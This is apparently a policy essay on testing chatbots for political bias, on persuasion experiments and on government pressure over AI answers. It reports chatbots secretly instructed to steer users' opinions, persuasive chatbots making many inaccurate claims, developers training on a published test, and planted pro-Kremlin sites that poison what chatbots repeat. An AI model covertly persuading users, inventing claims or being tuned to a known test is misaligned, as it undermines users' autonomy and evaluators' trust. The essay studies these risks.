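Anthropic and OpenAI both used their own models to judge answers, including answers from their own models. A judge may prefer writing that resembles its own, or share the political assumptions of the model it is judging. Anthropic checked for this by having other models score some of the same answers. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness 92% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed 94% of the time. Human graders doing a similar task agreed with each other only 85% of the time.

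AI judges can agree closely and still be wrong, because two models trained on much the same text could make the same mistakes. Human graders may disagree because their politics differ, and a test of political neutrality arguably should record that disagreement instead of removing it.

The judges disagreed most about Llama 4, the model with the worst score. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which an answer stated only that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. Claude marked such pairs as failures because the tested model had not done what the user asked. Claude's interpretation seems better for a test of helpfulness, but both judges followed the same instructions.

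Amayuelas and colleagues had three AI judges from different developers grade the same matched passages. The most lenient judge rated 97.2% of the pairs even-handed and the strictest 85.9%, a gap of 11 points, compared with eight between Gemini and GPT-5 in Anthropic's test. If an agency set its pass mark at 90%, identical answers could pass or fail depending on which company's model graded them.

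The three judges did agree on which topics had problems. By the main judge's count, between 60% and 75% of pairs were even-handed on gender, immigration and climate change, compared with 85.5% over all 14 topics. The imbalance was in the same direction in all 11 models. The AI judges that compared Grokipedia with Wikipedia also applied very different standards but produced the same ranking. An agency can reasonably use an AI judge to find weak topics, as long as it has people of different political views read a sample of the answers before it relies on the percentage.

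### Training for a known test

Anyone can download Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, which documents the prompts and the grading criteria. Critics can therefore check Anthropic's results, and agencies can run the test themselves. But a developer can also train a model on the test questions. OpenAI says it built its own evaluation to "test and train" its models.

Training a model for neutrality is legitimate. Since early 2024 Anthropic has rewarded Claude for traits such as answering so that nobody could identify it as liberal or conservative, and a model trained this way may treat people more fairly. But once a developer optimises for a particular test, a high score on it is weaker evidence of how the model handles questions outside the test.

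Bianchi and colleagues found a possible sign of this when they reversed their questions so that "yes" became the conservative answer instead of the liberal one. The pattern of answers should have reversed too, but most models shifted in unexpected ways. The researchers suggest that some models had seen similar questionnaires in training. A general tendency to say yes could also produce odd results. Either could happen without a company cheating, but both are reasons to distrust a score based on questions worded in only one direction.

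An agency can detect overfitting by keeping some of its prompts secret. If a model scores 98% on the published prompts and 85% on secret ones of the same kind and difficulty, the developer has probably tuned the model to the published prompts. The agency would have to replace the secret prompts regularly, since a vendor that runs the model on its own servers can see every prompt the agency sends.

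### What a test result can support

Current tests work best for comparing two versions of the same model. If the prompts, settings and judge stay the same, most of the tests' flaws affect both versions equally. The rise from 94.9% to 98.3% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 is good evidence that the newer model handles those matched requests more evenly. It would be much weaker evidence that Mythos 5.1 is more neutral than a competitor's model that another company tested with its own questions.

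Neutrality tests can also detect large asymmetries. If a model refuses nine out of ten conservative requests on a topic but only one out of ten liberal ones, and the pattern holds when the requests are reworded and translated, the gap can't reasonably be attributed to the choice of judge. The agency can show the vendor the refusals and ask what caused them. The model's answers alone won't show whether the developer intended the result.

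No existing test can certify that a model is neutral. A certificate would have to cover untested topics and languages, as well as users who reveal their politics halfway through a conversation. Anthropic's test covers only single replies to short requests. Whoever issued the certificate would also have to choose between conflicting definitions of neutrality. Anthropic says there is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it.

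A contract could instead require a vendor to report its results by topic on a named set of prompts, to disclose the model version, system prompt, language and judge used, and to repeat the test after every major update. Both parties could check whether the vendor had complied. If the contract only required the model to be neutral, the official who chose the topics and the judge would have considerable power over which companies passed.

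## What state influence over AI answers could do, and what could limit it

Experiments show that chatbots can change people's political opinions, sometimes by a lot. This is a large part of why it matters who decides which chatbots pass a neutrality test. In most of these experiments, though, the researchers had told the chatbot to argue for a position. A government order is more likely to change what a chatbot mentions, leaves out or refuses. The longest experiment on hidden persuasion in everyday use found a very small effect.

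### When a chatbot sets out to persuade

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. It ran on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. After talking to the conservative version, Democrats cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0.

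Only about half of the people with a biased chatbot noticed the bias, and noticing it didn't seem to protect them. The liberal and conservative versions used much the same rhetorical techniques but stressed different things, such as equity or the safety of citizens, so a government order about what to emphasize might have a similar effect. But the instructions in the experiment were blunt, and the researchers measured opinions only right after the conversation. The neutral version, which had no instruction to take sides, also raised support on obscure topics that liberals tend to support, which is apparently why the liberal version raised it no further.

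In a study that *Nature* published in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans talk to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). The team found larger effects in similar experiments in Canada and Poland. Chatbots arguing for right-leaning politicians made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, The Spokesman-Review reported. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it isn't clear whether the effects would carry over to a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

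*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment, with 76,977 British participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved opinion by about 9 points on a 100-point scale. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original change.

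Giving chatbots personal information about each user, which many people fear they will exploit, added less than one point to their persuasiveness. Post-training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness. A government might not need a leading company's help, because the researchers made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as one of those versions by using a second model to select its most convincing replies.

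Chatbots were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and those claims were often wrong. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue using information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of making so many claims.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders, including world-champion debaters who had researched the issues in advance. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, but its advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Participants were also very bad at noticing false claims, and whether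 they felt their partner had lied had almost nothing to do with how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. If a government ordered a developer to include a falsehood, most users would probably not catch it.

### A slight slant in ordinary use

None of these experiments shows how a chatbot with a slight political lean affects users who are thinking about something else. A Yale experiment comes closer, in which 1,912 people read summaries of two historical events from either GPT-4o or Wikipedia. The AI summaries were factually accurate and nobody had asked the model to persuade anyone, yet its default summaries led to more liberal opinions. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes the effects as modest but says they could compound.

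Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden steering over a longer period. They built a chatbot with most of the features of a commercial one and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly switched some users to a version that argued against their opinion of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The rest kept the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

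Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that in a hypothetical ballot on basic income, the hidden arguments would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The margin of error on the first figure runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the real effect on votes could be zero.

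One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage economic questions. But users whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances to argue were no more persuaded than other users. Passing remarks seem much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

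Politics is also a small part of what people do with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when elections came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude and requests for voting advice in 0.01%. Politics, public policy and social issues together made up about 5.75%.

This experiment is the best evidence so far on hidden political steering, and it suggests that multiplying the effect of one persuasive chat by the number of AI users overstates the risk. But it applies better to a company promoting a cause than to a state, because the chatbot had to wait for an opening, whereas a government that limits answers about its own record affects people when they ask. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to present it favourably. Users' opinions shifted by 0.168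 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

A national order could also cover every major chatbot at once, so a user who suspected a slant would have no better alternative. Because these experiments measured changes of opinion, they would not detect the harm to someone who never learns that a protest took place and so has no opinion about it.

### Missouri's letters about a ranking of presidents

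Some officials have tried to influence AI answers without a formal order. On 9 July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about how their chatbots ranked the last five presidents on antisemitism. His letter to Microsoft opened with a line about distorting facts, which he attributed to Mark Twain, and said AI was modernising the practice (Bailey, 2025).

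Bailey's evidence came from the campaign group MRC Free Speech America, which had asked six chatbots the question. Most ranked Trump last and one refused to answer, according to American Thinker's *‘Show us the code’* (2025), a conservative account that supported the letters. Bailey called the rankings "fake news" and a form of "censorship", The Jerusalem Post reported. He threatened the companies with a claim for deceptive business practices.

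To answer the request, a chatbot can look up what each president said and did about antisemitism, but it must judge how much weight to give a speech relative to a foreign policy decision. Bailey nevertheless called the answers "factually inaccurate". Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* pointed out that he was also contradicting another Republican campaign. Congressman Jim Jordan was investigating whether technology companies were censoring their AI, while Bailey was in effect complaining that they hadn't censored it enough.

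Bailey had also contradicted himself. Kazaryan and Haek, writing for the group The Future of Free Speech, point out that his name heads the 2023 complaint in the lawsuit that became *Murthy v. Missouri*, in which Missouri accused the Biden administration of pressing social networks to suppress speech. Two years later, he was pressing chatbot companies in much the same way.

The pressure is well documented, but no company is known to have changed an answer because of the letters. Bailey left office that September for a senior post at the FBI, and no lawsuit against the four companies appears to have followed. Still, the letters gave each company's lawyers a reason to worry about future rankings by its chatbot.

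### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can pressure an AI company through its purchasing as well as by letter. In 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that the company let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an adversary could exploit. The label threatened Anthropic's business with defence contractors as well as with the Pentagon.

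The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not about Claude's political answers. But a refusal is also an output, and the government could use the same threat to demand different answers about an election. The Pentagon had a reasonable argument that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces carry out. It could have ended the contract and bought from someone else. The supply-chain label went much further because it put pressure on business that the government wasn't paying for.

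Anthropic sued in March, and on the 26th a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation that Hegseth had issued under a separate law. These interim rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies.

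A small company with one large government customer and no money for lawyers would have found it much harder to refuse, and might have given in before anyone outside the company heard about the demand.

### Changes that nobody ordered

Companies may also adjust their models before any official asks, to avoid trouble. This anticipatory compliance is plausible but hard to prove, because there is no letter or contract to document it.

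An episode in India shows how hard it can be to tell whether state pressure changed an AI's answers. In February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether the prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. It answered that some experts had described his policies that way. A minister said publicly that the answer broke Indian law, and the government soon told companies to get permission before releasing unreliable models, a demand it dropped within weeks. In March Google announced that Gemini would not answer questions about India's coming election. Government pressure may have contributed to that decision, but so may Google's existing plans. Google had said in December 2023, before the dispute, that it would restrict election questions, and it did so in the United States too.

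The same doubt applies to American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias within four months of Trump's purchasing order. The order may have prompted the tests, but Anthropic had been training Claude to avoid sounding liberal or conservative since early 2024, when Biden was president. Any company that sells nationwide also has a commercial reason to avoid alienating customers on either side.

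The strongest sign that companies do more than a state requires comes from China, where Liu and colleagues found models refusing some criticism that state censors tend to leave alone. Even there, the models' behaviour doesn't reveal anyone's motive. Internal messages or training guidelines that changed just after an official complained would be better evidence.

Vague rules probably make the problem worse. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that an agency can use such rules to get results that would otherwise require a formal rule, which companies could challenge in court.

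### State media and planted websites

A government can also influence answers without contacting a developer, by changing the text that models learn from or find online. Hannah Waight and colleagues studied this in a paper that *Nature* published in May 2026. According to FDD, the research institute that wants labels on foreign state material, the paper found that models' answers were more favourable to countries with low press freedom.

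A comparison between countries can't prove that state media caused the difference, so Waight's team also trained a model on additional Chinese state media. The model's answers about China's government became more favourable. Together, the two findings are good evidence that state control of the press affects models, but they don't show that officials intended this effect.

The clearest suspected case of deliberate planting is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages but attract few human readers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots, when asked about 15 false claims the network was spreading, repeated them about a third of the time. Later that year a study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found false claims in only 5% of chatbots' answers and references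 to the network's sites in 8%. The references appeared mostly in answers on obscure subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered.

The two results are compatible. Someone who asks about a rumour that only the Pravda network has published may well get the network's version, while someone who asks a broad question about the war in Ukraine probably won't. The evidence supports the claim that planted pages fill gaps in what chatbots can find, but not the larger claim that Russia has changed how Western models answer questions in general.

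Planting could still become more effective. In an experiment cited by FDD, researchers tampered with a data set. AI systems drew false conclusions from it in about half of 450 trials and detected the tampering only 6% of the time. The Straits Times reported that Dewey Square Group, an American public-affairs firm, found that far-right websites and sites with very poor factual records had made their content easier for AI tools to read than highly factual sites had. When reputable publishers block AI companies from their articles, often for good commercial reasons, AI tools may rely more on other sources.

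Governments can also influence chatbot answers openly, through what their own agencies publish. A chatbot that treats official health agencies as reliable could repeat the new wording on vaccines and autism from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. To avoid that mistake, a developer would have to decide that the agency was wrong, and officials might call that decision ideological steering.

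### Who inherits the power

Critics of the FTC's proposal warn that a later commission would have the same power, so an order that supporters welcome today could help their opponents in a few years.

The next administration would inherit only some of these tools. A new president can revoke an executive order on the first day, and Vought's purchasing memo is due to expire more than a year before the next president takes office. But a court ruling that accepted the FTC's theory would last, and so would companies' habit of consulting officials before they release a model. Past officials have been quick to use tools like these, as Democrats did in the 1960s when they organised complaints against right-wing radio stations. Bailey's change of sides between 2023 and 2025 suggests that disliking a method when opponents use it does little to stop officials from using it themselves.

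This argument is not enough on its own, because every government inherits the tax office and the police from the last one, and few people see that as a reason to abolish them. The argument is stronger for AI answers because voters use chatbots to learn about the government that would hold the power. Elections are a weaker check on officials who can influence what people hear about them. The small effects that Velez and colleagues measured make this less frightening, but officials would still have a conflict of interest.

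The best reply is that Musk already has this power and voters can't remove him. He had Grok's answers rewritten overnight because he disliked them. Hackenburg and colleagues, who compared AI with expert debaters, warn that companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to the models. On this view, a government that must face elections is a safer supervisor than a few executives.

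This is a good reason to watch the companies closely, but a weaker one for letting officials choose the answers. An order leaves the company with its power and adds a second party with its own interest in the result. Companies also lean in different directions, so a user can compare Grok with ChatGPT, and would lose that comparison if both had to follow the same order.

Competition is not a strong check, however. In the experiment on basic income, people who used the slanted chatbot were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they sent about as many messages over the eight weeks as everybody else. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that concentration in the AI industry is a problem. They want the FTC to address it through competition law, which could give users more choice without an official having to read the answers.

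### What could limit official pressure

Published rules of behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, are the simplest safeguard. If a new model stopped discussing a politician's record, users could compare its behaviour with the published rules. If OpenAI rewrote the rules, users could compare the old and new versions.

Smaller changes would not show up in the document. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values, including honesty and human agency, and removed much of the detailed guidance on style. Broad values suit a more capable model, but they leave room for very different answers about immigration, so the model's answers could shift in emphasis without contradicting the text. The document also doesn't show whether an employee, a lawyer or a minister wanted a change. Publishing complete system prompts would add detail, but xAI's published version was incomplete in July 2025.

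A public record of government requests would show who asked for a change. Since 2010, Google has published figures on governments' demands to remove content. A similar record for AI could list every official request to change a model's answers, its legal basis and what the company did. It would reveal requests like the Missouri letters that were made privately, which nobody outside the company would otherwise see. US agencies can already ask vendors what they changed to comply with another government's rules, and could publish the replies with little effort.

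Such a record would not catch changes that a company made in anticipation of a request, and it might leave out secret military contracts. A company that depended on a government's goodwill could also describe a threat as a friendly conversation and not report it, so officials should have a duty to report as well.

Independent testing doesn't depend on anyone being honest about government requests. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders who repeat the same prompts over time could notice when the answers become more political. Based on their figures, an auditor who had 100 everyday conversations with the slanted chatbot would expect it to bring up basic income about three times, and would have roughly a 3% chance of seeing no mention at all. A few mentions would be weak evidence, since an ordinary chatbot may bring up basic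 income too. Comparing how the old and new versions answer the same economic questions would work much better.

Such testing detects sudden changes well, but it would miss a slant that was present from the first release or that appears only for certain users. The choice of questions and judge can also distort any score. Nor can testing identify the cause of a change. An auditor might establish that a chatbot had become more favorable to a president without knowing whether the government had contacted the company beforehand.

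Courts can uncover government pressure on an AI company, because a judge can order both sides to produce documents. In the Anthropic case a judge acted within weeks, but the threat was public and the company was willing to fight. Courts are much less useful against quiet pressure, because users can rarely prove it and the company may prefer to keep the government as a customer. A lawsuit also takes longer than changing a system prompt.

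Congress could make it easier to sue federal officials by passing the JAWBONE Act. The White House suggested something similar in its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence of March 2026. According to Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, the White House proposed that Americans be able to seek redress when federal agencies try to censor expression on AI platforms or dictate the information those platforms provide. The framework has no legal force unless Congress turns it into law.

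Both proposals cover only federal officials, so neither would have applied to Bailey, who worked for a state. They also wouldn't address foreign propaganda in training data. It is unclear how they would treat the administration's own policies. The FTC cites the White House framework to support its accuracy proposal, but a developer could plausibly argue that the FTC's proposal is itself an attempt to dictate what AI platforms tell people. If Congress creates a right to sue, it should allow suits against state officials too and require a public record of requests, since people can't sue over pressure they don't know about.
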